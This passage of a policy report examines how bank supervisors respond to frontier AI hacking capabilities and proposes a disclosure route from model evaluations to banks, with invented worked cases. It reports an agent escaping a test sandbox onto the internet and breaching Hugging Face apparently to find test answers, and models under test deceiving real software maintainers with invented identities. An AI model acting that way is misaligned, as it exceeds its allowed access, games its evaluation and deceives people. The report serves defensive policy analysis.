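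In return, the ECB postponed its yearly questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027. It also offered to consider, case by case, adjusting inspections and less relevant repairs. The delay makes sense because the same specialists often have to answer the questionnaire and fix the systems, but the ECB will get its regular data five months later while the threat is changing quickly.

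The ECB has not yet published any results from the plans. On 9 November it told euro-area finance ministers that it was assessing the plans and would share feedback on good practices. Buch said on 7 December that the assessment was still under way, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). Walker's figure of 92% of lenders with technology deficiencies came from the ECB's yearly review, so it doesn't show whether the plans are any good.

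The ECB has promised banks a *horizontal analysis*, which compares all the plans on the same points. This could help banks see where their plans are outliers, which they couldn't discover alone. For example, if most banks plan to patch internet-facing servers within three days, five banks that plan to take 30 days would learn that they are much slower than the rest.

New York's financial regulator ties its advice more closely to AI models. It lists extra measures for firms to consider in a "heightened cyber security threat environment", and counts the release of a frontier model that materially changes cyber risk as one cause of such an environment. Evidence of a model's capabilities therefore helps determine when firms should consider these measures, but someone still has to judge whether a new model has changed the risk enough.

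### Reviews and inspections

The FCA asked firms what happened when they used the models, and published the results of this multi-firm review around the start of September. According to the law firm Linklaters, firms found frontier AI most effective when they combined it with specialist tools, human experts and a robust way of checking its output. Without these, they got large numbers of findings that were technically possible but hard to confirm, rank or act on.

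Several firms in the FCA's review also found that their own repair teams, engineers and procedures for changing systems could not keep up. Anthropic's figures show the same bottleneck among the volunteers who maintain open-source software.

The models could also combine minor flaws into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal the name of a backup server, and another might let any employee's account read its files, including the passwords for the payment system. A bank that prioritizes repairs by severity score could leave both flaws unfixed for months. The FCA reports that firms are therefore also considering how easily an attacker could use a flaw and which service it would affect.

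The evidence in the FCA's review is more useful to a bank than a laboratory score because it comes from firms with real systems and constraints, but it doesn't show how common each problem is. The FCA introduced no new rules with the review, but Linklaters expects supervisors to ask firms about the same subjects.

Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has created a new division to carry out "IT spotlight" inspections, according to its president. These take far less time than full reviews. A short inspection on one subject, such as how quickly a bank installs urgent patches, could respond to a new AI model before a newer one replaces it. By the time a full inspection reports, two newer models might have been released.

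### Stress tests and exercises

In a cyber stress test, the supervisor assumes that an attack has succeeded, without having testers attempt one, and examines how the bank would keep its services running and recover. The Bank of England plans to include frontier AI in its 2027 test.

Evidence about AI models' hacking ability suits scenario exercises fairly well because it can inform their assumptions. Suppose a 2024 scenario had one bank losing its payment engine over a weekend. After the spring evaluations, a supervisor could reasonably assume that attackers exploit the same new flaw at eight banks in one night. The exercise would have to find out how long the eight banks would need to restore their systems, because the evaluations can't show that.

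Crisanto and colleagues report that the Hong Kong Monetary Authority is developing a cyber resilience testing framework with the industry to strengthen banks' response and recovery. The framework appears to put more weight on what happens after a break-in than iCAST, the territory's existing threat-led test, does. This is in line with a June circular in which the authority asked banks to assume attacks at machine speed and scale. The framework has not yet produced any evidence about banks.

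### Task forces and sharing groups

Several authorities have set up groups to share information about frontier AI or have asked existing groups to do so. The table draws on Crisanto and colleagues, and on Buch's letter for the industry's own sharing body.

| Group or request | Who takes part | What they exchange, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|
| Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, UK | Banks, market infrastructures, insurers, financial authorities and the National Cyber Security Centre | Voluntary guidance on governance, protection and response |
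| Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks, Hong Kong | Public and private experts | Threat intelligence |
| Task force of the Monetary Authority of Singapore and the Association of Banks in Singapore | The central bank and the banking industry | Ways of using AI for defence; guidance on detecting and stopping attacks |
| Public-private working group, Japan | Financial institutions, technology firms, government agencies and the central bank | A common understanding of the threats |
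| APRA's request, Australia | Organisations with early access to frontier models, and their peers | Defensive lessons and information about vulnerabilities |
| Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) | Its member institutions | Advisories on preparing for AI-enabled discovery of flaws, including at suppliers |

Most of this is general advice or threat intelligence. Only the Australian initiative explicitly covers vulnerabilities found by organisations with the strongest models. It could therefore give smaller banks the most useful information, but APRA only encouraged firms to share. Crisanto and colleagues give no example of one Australian bank reporting a flaw to another as a result.

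The British group's June guidance is the most specific about speed. The group expects the time available for repairs to shrink from weeks to days and, in some cases, to hours. It otherwise relies on established controls, as the authorities do. The ECB listed this guidance and two FS-ISAC advisories as references in its July letter, so euro-area banks also received advice written by British firms and an industry body.

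### The international bodies

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) addressed a formal warning to the EU's supervising authorities, dated 25 June and published on 7 July, the day Buch wrote to the banks. The warning described frontier AI as a paradigm shift with systemic consequences, according to Capco's *The ECB and ESRB’s wake-up call*. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities then issued a joint statement calling for stronger governance and a more consistent approach among supervisors (Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026)).

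Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August that frontier AI could alter the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He wanted firms and authorities to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once. He also wanted firms to be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines because nothing on the old ones can be trusted.

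Crisanto and colleagues compared responses in 11 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and found that authorities were generally reinforcing existing rules on cyber risk and resilience rather than creating special regimes for AI. International standards already expect banks to patch their software, know which systems their critical services depend on and practise recovery. The main addition is for banks that use autonomous AI agents themselves. These banks need to record what the agents do, limit the agents' access, require human approval for important actions and have a reliable way to stop the agents.

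Officials from the jurisdictions the paper covers commented on it before publication, so it is a good source on what the authorities did but a weaker one on whether they did enough.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, one person used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal more than 150 gigabytes of data. Ordinary measures such as patching, changing passwords and separating networks could have removed many of the weaknesses. This supports the authorities' choice not to write a new rule about AI, which would have added little to the existing rules that the agencies had neglected.

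An incident in July weakens the case for relying on existing rules. OpenAI was running an internal test based on ExploitGym, with safeguards relaxed, when an agent used an unknown flaw to escape onto the internet. It then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. No bank could have patched an unknown flaw. But the existing rules also require monitoring, which still worked in this case. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours.

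### What evidence the authorities had

Supervisors mostly relied on public evidence. Crisanto and colleagues cite AISI's published scores, the ExploitGym results, statements by Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports from security companies. The ESRB had used AISI's simulated network in its own analysis. Buch's letter refers to the ESRB's warning but does not name a model or quote a score. Chief executives of euro-area banks therefore received a list of things to do, and would have had to follow the references to learn how strong the evidence was.

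Leaving the scores out of the letter did little harm, because a figure from May would have been out of date by the October deadline, and Buch told banks to treat the change as long-term and not as a risk from any single tool. But without the scores, banks can't tell from the letter which new results should make them revise their plans.

No financial supervisor is publicly known to receive unpublished evaluation results regularly from a developer. Crisanto and colleagues describe no such arrangement in any of the 11 jurisdictions. Anthropic's planned briefing of the FSB would have been an exception, but it is unclear whether it took place. British supervisors, who have met AISI's evaluators, are probably the best informed, but what AISI told them beyond its published reports is not public. The US Treasury receives unpublished findings through Gold Eagle, but these concern individual flaws,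 not how capable a model is.

The ECB and the FCA do hold unpublished evidence from the banks themselves. The action plans show what each bank thinks it can patch and by when, and the firms in the FCA's review described what the models had done on their systems. Supervisors can compare these accounts across the industry, which neither AISI nor Anthropic can do.

Access to evaluations may improve. The European Commission plans to set up an EU capacity in 2027 to evaluate models, including their hacking ability. In July Bailey called for stronger international coordination on testing frontier models before release. Neither proposal yet includes a way to pass the results to bank supervisors.

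### Can banks act on general warnings?

A security chief could object that all these letters amount to "patch faster", which banks had heard before April. The ECB's answer is the annex to Buch's letter, which is fairly concrete. It suggests that banks:

- identify all their software, including open-source components
- repair the systems at the edge of the network first, then those in the cloud and on their own premises
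- write emergency patching into supplier contracts
- practise for an attack that uses a zero-day flaw, and for the loss of a cloud service.

A bank can act on each of these measures, but the ECB offers them for consideration and sets no maximum time for a patch. A bank that takes 30 days therefore can't tell from the letter whether that is too slow. The British guidance comes closer to answering that because it gives times in days and hours, but it doesn't help a bank that is allowed to change its payment system only twice a week.

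More detail from supervisors would help some banks more than others. The firms in the FCA's review that had run the models already had more findings than they could handle, and a longer list from their supervisor would have added to the backlog. More detail would be more useful to a small bank without access to such a model, because it has a general warning and few findings of its own to act on.

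Clancy (2026), in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis*, reported on 3 December that critics were urging authorities to develop "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies. The point about patching is a fair criticism of letters addressed to banks. Although a mid-sized bank can follow the ECB's advice and ask for faster patches in its next contract with Microsoft, it has little power to make Microsoft agree.

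## What would a route from model evaluation to bank look like if it borrowed from these tests?

A threat-led test has fixed steps, people who approve each one and a written plan at the end. No authority has published a route that applies those steps to evidence about AI models. The route below therefore combines the testing rules with researchers' proposals, and adds new suggestions where neither helps. Its deadlines are starting points for debate.

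### The 2024 blueprint

The closest existing design, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), predates the models that alarmed the banks. This proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, drew on interviews with 66 experts. It adapted private reporting, a practice used for software flaws, to cover "dual-use" abilities, which can serve attackers as well as defenders. *Finders*, such as developers, evaluators and independent researchers, would report a worrying ability to a *coordinator*, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to *defenders*, such as government agencies, AI companies and cyber defence teams, before the public heard about them.

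In the proposal's hypothetical cyber case, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA verifies the result, and federal agencies use the model to find and patch flaws in several sectors. A year later an adversary builds a similar model and achieves very little with it.

Some of this happened in 2026, but Anthropic organised the defensive work through Project Glasswing, and the government's clearing house, Gold Eagle, opened three months later. Gold Eagle takes reports of flaws rather than the reports of models' abilities that the 2024 coordinator would have taken. The year's head start now looks optimistic, given how closely downloadable models follow the frontier.

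The proposal also explains why reports might never arrive. Companies worried about leaked trade secrets and damaged reputations, and researchers might break the law by confirming a dangerous ability. At the time, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report certain evaluation results to the US government, and IAPS wanted stronger requirements. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

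IAPS's follow-up memo, *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security as the clearing house and called for Congress to make the reporting of evaluation results mandatory. It warned that no one was clearly responsible for responding to particular kinds of AI threat. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers inform industry and civil society as well as government.

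Mythos revived the idea. Aspen Digital proposed "Responsible Advanced Access", modelled on coordinated disclosure. IAPS asked the White House to improve information sharing between agencies and companies, according to Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks*. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) called for an AI Threat Fusion Center where officials and developers could exchange classified information, starting with biological threats because the channels for cyber threats are already better developed.

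Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, doubts that new institutions are the answer. He told Congress in *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) that building on existing channels would be faster. The Forum's six member companies, none of them a bank, already have a voluntary agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities.

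These proposals focus on getting evidence out of the developer. Threat-led testing has more to offer for the later step, when a bank has to act on that evidence.

### Eight stages

| Stage | Rule in threat-led tests | Does it transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The authority orders a test, normally every three years | No, because models change too quickly |
| Confirmation | Test managers follow every phase, and the final report lists any help the testers had | Yes |
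| Sorting | Threat intelligence and test findings go into separate reports | Yes, with an added category for capability evidence |
| Recipients | Only a small control team knows about the test | Yes for unpatched flaws, no for capability evidence |
| Message | Officials' copies can leave out details that would help an attacker | Yes |
| Duty to respond | The bank submits a remediation plan within eight weeks of complete reports | Partly: eight weeks is too slow for a serious flaw, and capability evidence names nothing to repair |
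| Check | Testers and defenders replay the attack, but EU rules require no retest | Partly: the route needs a retest |
| Lessons | Regulators publish anonymised summaries | Yes, but more often and with more detail |

### Why a calendar won't do

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task a model can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that trend held, the length would grow about 200-fold over a three-year testing cycle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete 16-minute tasks four times in five, and after three years of such growth a model could complete 54-hour tasks, more than a week's work for an expert, at the same rate.

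This assumes that the trend continues for three years, and AISI says its curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". The result is also sensitive to the doubling time. The table includes estimates that The Decoder reports from Lyptus Research, which used a 50% success rate.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Doublings in 36 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | AISI, fastest estimate after leaving out any one model | 8.8 | about 440-fold |
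| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 7.7 | about 200-fold |
| 5.0 months | AISI, slowest estimate after leaving out any one model | 7.2 | about 150-fold |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 6.3 | about 80-fold |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 4.5 | about 23-fold |
| 9.8 months | Lyptus Research, since 2019 | 3.7 | about 13-fold |

Even on the slowest trend, a bank that tested in 2026 would have an outdated picture of its attackers well before 2029. These figures do not mean that an attack on a bank becomes 200 times, or even 13 times, more likely to succeed, because AISI's tasks are puzzles without defenders.

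The route should therefore start when a model does something that changes what a bank ought to assume. Suitable triggers might be:

- a model takes over a simulated network that has working monitoring and people responding to alarms
- a model writes working exploits for most newly patched flaws with standard defences switched on
- a downloadable model matches an ability that only restricted models had before
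- investigators find attackers using such an ability against a financial institution.

These triggers describe what a model did, because scores eventually stop being informative. Adrian and colleagues point out that Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks. A much stronger successor would also score 100%, so a supervisor relying on that score would see no change.

Waiting for a model's public release would also be a mistake. AISI got its stronger May results from a newer version of Mythos Preview, without a new model release. Developers run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, according to IAPS's *Scaling Securely*. Developers' own danger thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum discusses, would be convenient triggers, but a developer that sets the threshold and decides when its model has crossed it would also be deciding when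 banks hear about it.

Meserole's testimony supports reviewing on a fixed schedule. He says recent models are on a long-running trend and should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025 researchers forecast a score of 87% on a software engineering benchmark by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos reached 93%. If progress is that regular, a review every few months would be nearly as good as a trigger and much easier to staff. But progress on AISI's hacking tests has been less regular, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above the trend. A sensible compromise is to use triggers and add a review whenever six months pass without a trigger. On AISI's trend, the hacking tasks models can complete would be about 2.4 times longer by then.

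### From a result to a message

Someone other than the party that produced the evidence should repeat or review it before a warning goes out. Following the testing rule about leg-ups, a capability report should list the access the model started with, its token budget, any source code it had, the defences that were running and any mistakes in the set-up. Without that list, a reader of December's Zero Energy result wouldn't know that an error had given the model a head start. Five working days might be a reasonable limit for this check, after which the coordinator could send an important result marked as unconfirmed.

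Banks and market infrastructures could help make the evaluations more realistic. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest encouraging operators of systemic infrastructure to help test new models before release. Current evaluations reveal very little about payment environments, so a settlement operator could supply a replica of its own.

The coordinator then sorts the evidence by kind and splits anything that contains more than one kind. Anthropic's April announcement, for example, would have become a capability notice for every bank and thousands of private reports to software makers.

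Threat intelligence will often be the thinnest of the three. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that evidence of real misuse has lagged behind evaluations of what models can do, and that malicious activity is moving to open-weight models, where developers see less of it. The Forum planned to map real misuse across several kinds of observer and to brief governments and AI safety institutes by November 2026. A route that waited for proof of misuse would usually start too late, but such proof should make a warning already sent more urgent.

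Tests are kept secret so that defenders can't prepare, but this route is meant to help them prepare, so there's no reason to hide evidence of a model's capabilities from them. If the developer hasn't announced the model yet, the notice can leave out its name. It still makes sense to share details of unpatched flaws with only a few people, to keep them from attackers.

Each type of message should always have the same fields, so that a bank can compare it with the last one. For a capability notice, the fields could be what the model did, under what conditions, who can use it now, which defences stopped it, which assumption the bank should revisit and when the notice expires. The expiry date matters because newer models soon overtake any result. For a notice about a flaw, the fields could be the product and versions affected, the interim protection, the patch date and the date on which the details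 become public.

Hersman describes an intelligence practice that would help, the "tear line", in which an agency prepares a less secret version of a report so that more people can read it. The 2024 proposal also included a shared vocabulary for ranking reports, based on a method that sorts software flaws by what each party should do about them.

### What the bank would owe in return

A bank that receives a capability notice could have four weeks to write down which of its assumptions are affected, what it will change and by when. If it planned no changes, it would explain why, as EU banks already do when they leave a function out of a test. A senior manager would sign the answer. British supervisors could probably ask for this without a new rule, because the FCA already told firms in a joint statement published in May that they "need to take action" on these risks under the operational resilience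 rules.

For a serious flaw, the bank would first confirm within one working day whether it runs the affected software, then put the interim protection in place. The deadline for installing the patch should depend on the factors in the FCA's review, which, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), also include how exposed the system is and what other protections exist.

For the check, the bank repeats the attack described in the notice and confirms that it now fails. A supervisor could ask a sample of banks, perhaps one in ten, for the evidence.

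Banks will be reluctant to answer honestly if supervisors use the answers against them. Hersman wants firewalls that stop officials from using shared threat information for punishment. Threat-led tests offer a weaker version of this protection, since nobody passes or fails. A complete firewall would go too far in banking, because supervisors couldn't act against a bank that ignored every notice. Under a narrower rule, a bank would face no penalty for an honest answer, but could face one for not answering or for not doing what it promised.

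The lessons should come out quarterly, because a yearly summary would cover several generations of models. They can also name the product once the weakness is fixed, which the summaries of threat-led tests don't do. Aldasoro and colleagues want information sharing to be more reciprocal, and banks could contribute by reporting which defences worked. If 30 banks report that a second proof of identity stopped the attack and network barriers did not, evaluators will learn something their simulated networks can't show.

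### Where the comparison breaks

A tested bank must take part, and it is responsible for fixing most of the weaknesses that testers find, or for raising them with a supplier under contract. A model might instead find a flaw in a free payment library that thousands of organisations use and none of them owns. A duty on banks can make them filter dangerous files, but it can't make the library's volunteer maintainers write a patch. The maintainers need engineers or money, because a deadline wouldn't give them more time to do the work. Authorities could press large suppliers directly, as the critics in Clancy's report urge.

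No one is responsible for acting on capability evidence. The bank can close the finding about the shared administrator's account in the earlier remediation plan once the old route into the payment system no longer works, but it can never close a finding that "models can now take over small networks". It can only show that it has changed its plans, which a supervisor will find harder to judge than a repair.

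Each test also has a lead authority, even when the bank operates in several countries. But a new model reaches banks in dozens of countries on the same day, and no authority leads for all of them. In June 2026 a US directive cut foreign users off from Mythos 5, and the foreign banks' supervisors had no part in the decision.

Unlike testers, developers have no contract that requires them to report their findings to a bank. Adrian and colleagues describe the governance of frontier AI as largely voluntary and led by developers. Until a law requires developers to report, the first step of the route depends on their goodwill.

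The number of flaws is another problem. British regulators drew their 2025 lessons from 13 tests, and an official can follow each test in person. Anthropic alone reported about 149 open-source flaws a week between May and November, or about 30 every working day. The 2024 proposal warned that companies unsure what to report might send too much and swamp the coordinator. Meserole likewise wants channels to favour "signal rather than volume". Banks should therefore hear in advance only about confirmed, serious flaws in software that supports critical functions, and receive the rest as ordinary updates.

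### Case one: a new ability, but no flaw

In this invented case, an evaluator tests an unreleased model on Monday 1 February 2027. The model takes over a simulated company network with monitoring switched on in four of ten attempts. This meets a trigger, so a second evaluator reviews the logs. By Friday it has found that the monitoring software had crashed during two of the successful attempts. It discards both, leaving two successes in eight valid attempts. On 8 February the coordinator sends every supervisor and bank this notice:

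| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | The model took over a monitored network of 200 machines in two of eight attempts, in seven and nine hours |
| Conditions | It started with an ordinary employee's login; the evaluators had switched off its safeguards; staff responded to alarms only in office hours |
| Who can use it now | The developer and its evaluators; the developer plans a public release in March |
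| What stopped it | A second proof of identity for administrators, in four of the six failed attempts |
| Assumption to revisit | How long an intruder needs to get from an employee's login to an administrator's account |
| Expires | 31 July 2027 |

A mid-sized bank has assumed that this takes an intruder about three days, so it has only two analysts on duty at night. In its last exercise, they took 11 hours to lock a stolen account. On 8 March the bank files a one-page answer. It will now plan for seven hours, and by 30 April its software will automatically lock any administrator's account that sets off two alarms at night. The bank already requires a second proof of identity for most administrators, but the review finds 14 administrator accounts without one.

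In May the bank's testers log in at two in the morning with an ordinary employee's account and try to gain administrator access. The software locks them out after 40 minutes. In July a downloadable model succeeds on the same simulated network, and the coordinator renews the notice. Models already had this ability, but criminals can now use it without a developer watching, so the bank plans to isolate its payment systems in 2028 instead of 2029.

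Eight attempts, two of them successful, is a small sample, and a real network differs from a simulated one, so the bank might have spent money on a threat that never reached it. But it would also have needed the changes against a skilled human intruder, and that is a good test of whether a response to capability evidence is sensible. A smaller bank that rents its payment system could respond to the same notice by asking its supplier how quickly it locks a stolen account at night.

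### Case two: a flaw in payment software

The second case uses the free payment library with the overlong account name again, with the same timeline up to the patch. Suppliers again need 30 days to update their own products. In the earlier version, the maintainers published the patch at once, so attackers could study it for 73 days before a bank that depended on a supplier had finished updating.

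| Day | Step | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | The developer reproduces the flaw and tells the maintainers | Full report, with the malicious file |
| 12 | The developer tells the coordinator which product is affected | Name and severity only |
| 15 | The coordinator searches the registers of technology contracts and asks suppliers what their products contain; it finds three suppliers that serve 140 banks | List of affected suppliers |
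| 24 | The maintainers finish the patch and share it with the three suppliers | Draft patch, under embargo |
| 51 | The coordinator tells the 140 banks to reserve time for an urgent update | Advance notice, without the flaw or the library's name |
| 54 | The maintainers and suppliers publish their patches together | Full notice, with a filter that blocks overlong names |
| 55 | The bank switches on the filter and confirms that it stops the malicious file | Test record |
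| 57 | The bank installs the patch in its Sunday slot, tests again and searches its logs | Closing report |
| 90 | The developer publishes the details | Public disclosure |

The bank is now exposed for one day after the patch is published, instead of 73. However, organisations that use the library directly wait 30 days longer for a patch that already exists, and the flaw must stay secret throughout. If the coordinator sees any sign of a leak or an attack, it should ask for the patch to be published immediately, along with the filter.

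Telling more organisations the details makes a leak much more likely. Suppose each organisation that knows them has an independent 2% chance of leaking them. With three suppliers, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. If the coordinator also told all 140 banks on day 24, it would be about 94%. The advance notice on day 51 is a compromise that lets a bank reserve its Sunday slot without knowing what the flaw is.

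The coordinator's list will be incomplete. A fourth supplier might use the library in an invoicing product without knowing it, so the notice on day 54 has to be public. If 140 banks switch on the filter the same evening and it rejects genuine salary payments from companies with long names, thousands of people could go unpaid. The notice should therefore tell banks to hold suspicious files for staff to check instead of deleting them, and the operator of the settlement system should know the date in advance.

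### Measuring whether it works

Counting warnings or installed patches would measure activity without showing that banks were safer. A better measure is "time to verified exposure reduction", which appears in *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a research paper by the Dubai Financial Services Authority. The authority regulates firms in the Dubai International Financial Centre, but the paper creates no requirements for them.

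For this route, the clock could stop once the bank has confirmed that the attack no longer works, whether because of a patch, a filter or a disconnected machine. In the second case, that happens on day 55. If the bank had patched nine of its ten servers and forgotten the tenth, the clock would still be running.

The right starting date depends on whose speed is being measured. The bank took one day from the publication of the patch, and a supervisor can fairly judge it by that figure. The whole chain took 55 days from discovery, which also reflects the speed of the developer, the maintainers, the suppliers and the coordinator. Publishing only the bank's figure would leave out most of the delay.

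Averages can also hide the slowest banks. If 90 banks reduce their exposure in two days and ten take 60 days, the median is two days and the mean about eight, but attackers will look for the ten that are still exposed. The coordinator should publish the time by which 95% of banks had finished, which in this example is 60 days.

Capability notices need other measures because they don't identify a specific exposure that banks could reduce. One measure is how long a bank takes to detect and lock out testers in a night-time drill. That time fell from 11 hours to 40 minutes in the first case, although the two exercises were not identical. Another is the share of notices that led at least one bank to change something. If nine in ten led to no change, the triggers would be too sensitive and banks would soon stop reading the notices. The coordinator should also record every embargoed flaw that leaked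 early, because the harm from a leak can outweigh the benefit of the notice.

Banks would supply most of these figures and could make their results look better than they are, so supervisors would need to check a sample against the banks' logs. Supervisors would also need figures from before the route opened. Six months of ordinary patching times from the same banks would be enough for a rough comparison, although other changes, such as the ECB's July letter, would make it hard to attribute any improvement to the route alone.

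## Who should run the route, and who should be told first?

The route needs a coordinator to confirm the evidence, write the notices and decide who receives them, but no authority has given anyone that job. Five kinds of organisation could take it on, and each already does part of the work.

### Five candidates

| Candidate | Speed | Technical skill | Trust | Power over banks | Secrecy | Reach across borders |
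|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Knows first | Highest on its own models | Weak, because it sells them | None, but it controls access | Good while few people know | Worldwide customers, subject to US orders |
| Government evaluator (AISI in the UK, CAISI in the US) | Fast if developers give early access | High on models, low on banks' systems | Fairly strong | None | Good | National |
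| Clearing house (Gold Eagle) | Untested | Depends on partners | Mixed | None | Holds a tempting store of flaws | Mainly American |
| Supervisor (ECB, Bank of England) | Slow | High on banks, low on models | Mixed, because it can punish | Strong | Strong legal duties | Established links with other supervisors |
| Sharing group (FS-ISAC) | Fast once informed | Varies by member | Strong among members | None | Weak when many members know | International membership |

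A developer can start before anyone else knows there is something to report. The economist Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, finds that the first Glasswing firms were already using Mythos Preview in March, a month before the announcement, and that the number of flaws they disclosed nearly doubled that month, whereas Gold Eagle opened in July. But if a developer ran the route, a private company would decide who gets to defend themselves first. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) criticises fully closed models for this reason, arguing that they leave defence dependent on "a vendor's private allocation decisions".

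Government evaluators have no model to sell, and they can test rival models on the same tasks. The US evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will see models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). But these arrangements depend on the developers' consent, and evaluators have had accidents. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July, models under test at AISI took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and the behaviour included inventing GitHub identities and deceiving real software maintainers. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and live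 monitoring, which a settlement operator would want to see working before lending AISI a replica of its systems.

A flaw in a free payment library may affect hospitals and tax offices as well as banks. A clearing house can deal with all of them together and contact the maintainers once, which no purely financial body could do. But it is hard to persuade people to send it their secrets. After Gold Eagle's launch, the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor expected that American banking agencies might come to treat participation as sound practice, so banks could feel obliged to take part before they knew how safe their data would be. Foreign banks have a further reason for caution, because the Treasury had to consult the National Security Agency (NSA) when setting up the clearing house, and the NSA also collects foreign intelligence, for which it can use unpatched flaws.

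Only a supervisor can require a bank to respond to a notice. Supervisors also know which suppliers banks share, and they already exchange information across borders. But the ECB's letter went out 91 days after Anthropic's announcement, and supervisors have little independent knowledge of the models. Adrian and colleagues warn that authorities may underestimate what a model can do if they rely too heavily on benchmark scores or developers' own certifications.

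The main attraction of a sharing group such as FS-ISAC is that banks may tell each other things they would hesitate to tell a supervisor. The ESRB suggests extending existing industry initiatives to frontier models, partly because many of the costs are fixed and so are hardest for smaller institutions to afford. For example, a scanning team that costs €600,000 a year may be too expensive for one small bank, but 20 banks could share it for €30,000 each. However, a sharing group cannot make developers tell it anything, and an unpatched flaw is hard to keep secret among many members.

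No candidate does well on everything, so it would make sense to divide the job by type of evidence. An evaluator could confirm capability evidence and send the notice to supervisors and sharing groups on the same day. A clearing house or national cyber agency could handle software flaws, dealing mostly with software makers and suppliers. Supervisors would collect the banks' answers without holding a list of unpatched flaws. Countries without an evaluator would depend on someone else's, as most of the EU would until the Commission's planned evaluation capacity opens in 2027.

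### The case for giving defenders a head start

Access to a model is harder to share than a notice about its abilities, because attackers as well as defenders can use the model to find flaws.

Favouring defenders is usually called *differential access*. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a framework for developers, describes three levels. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, release medium-risk ones to users they have checked, and give only a few defenders the most dangerous ones. They would choose those defenders by how much others depend on them and whether they could use the model safely. Withholding a model from everyone is also risky, because attackers may steal it, build a similar one or download an open model that is nearly as capable.

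Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turn the argument into a mathematical game in *The Oracle's Gambit*. A developer first chooses when attackers and defenders each get the new model. Attackers then try to find a flaw and build an exploit, while defenders try to find the same flaw, then write, test and release a patch. In each round, each side's chance of completing a step depends on the model it is using. Once a patch is out, users install it gradually, and attackers can work backwards from it to the flaw.

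A simplified example with invented numbers shows the basic mechanism. Suppose that with the old model, each step has a 50% chance of succeeding in any given week, so it takes two weeks on average. With the new model, each step takes one week. Releasing a finished patch always takes one week.

| Who has the new model | Attackers have an exploit after | Defenders release a patch after |
|---|---|---|
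| Nobody | 4 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Both sides | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Defenders only | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |

Defenders have more steps to complete, so they finish after attackers unless they have the better AI model. In this example, equal access narrows the gap slightly. In Landolt and colleagues' full game, equal access does not help defenders and can leave them worse off, while a defenders-first release does best across the range of abilities they tried. Those abilities came from a panel of language models, not from measurements. The game also has only one defender, so it can't show whether a large or small bank should get access first.

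Mosk studied the effects of a head start by comparing 13 large American firms that had early access with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer to fix reported ones. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%.

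The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell because firms disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. Suppose firms normally disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14. If firms disclose 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops from 1.4% to about 0.6%. The result is good evidence that the extra disclosures did not help attackers. It is weaker evidence that early access made anyone safer, although attackers can't later use a flaw that firms have removed. Mosk also can't observe whether customers installed the patches. Only one of the 13 firms, JPMorgan Chase, is a bank.

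### The banks and countries that wait

When some defenders get access first, the rest have to wait. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May that banks of all sizes had expressed concern about access to Mythos (Kutler and Weldon, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos*). At the end of that month, Bailey said British banks had not yet worked out access. He argued that banks are too interconnected, and cyber risk spreads too easily between them, for each country to have its own approach.

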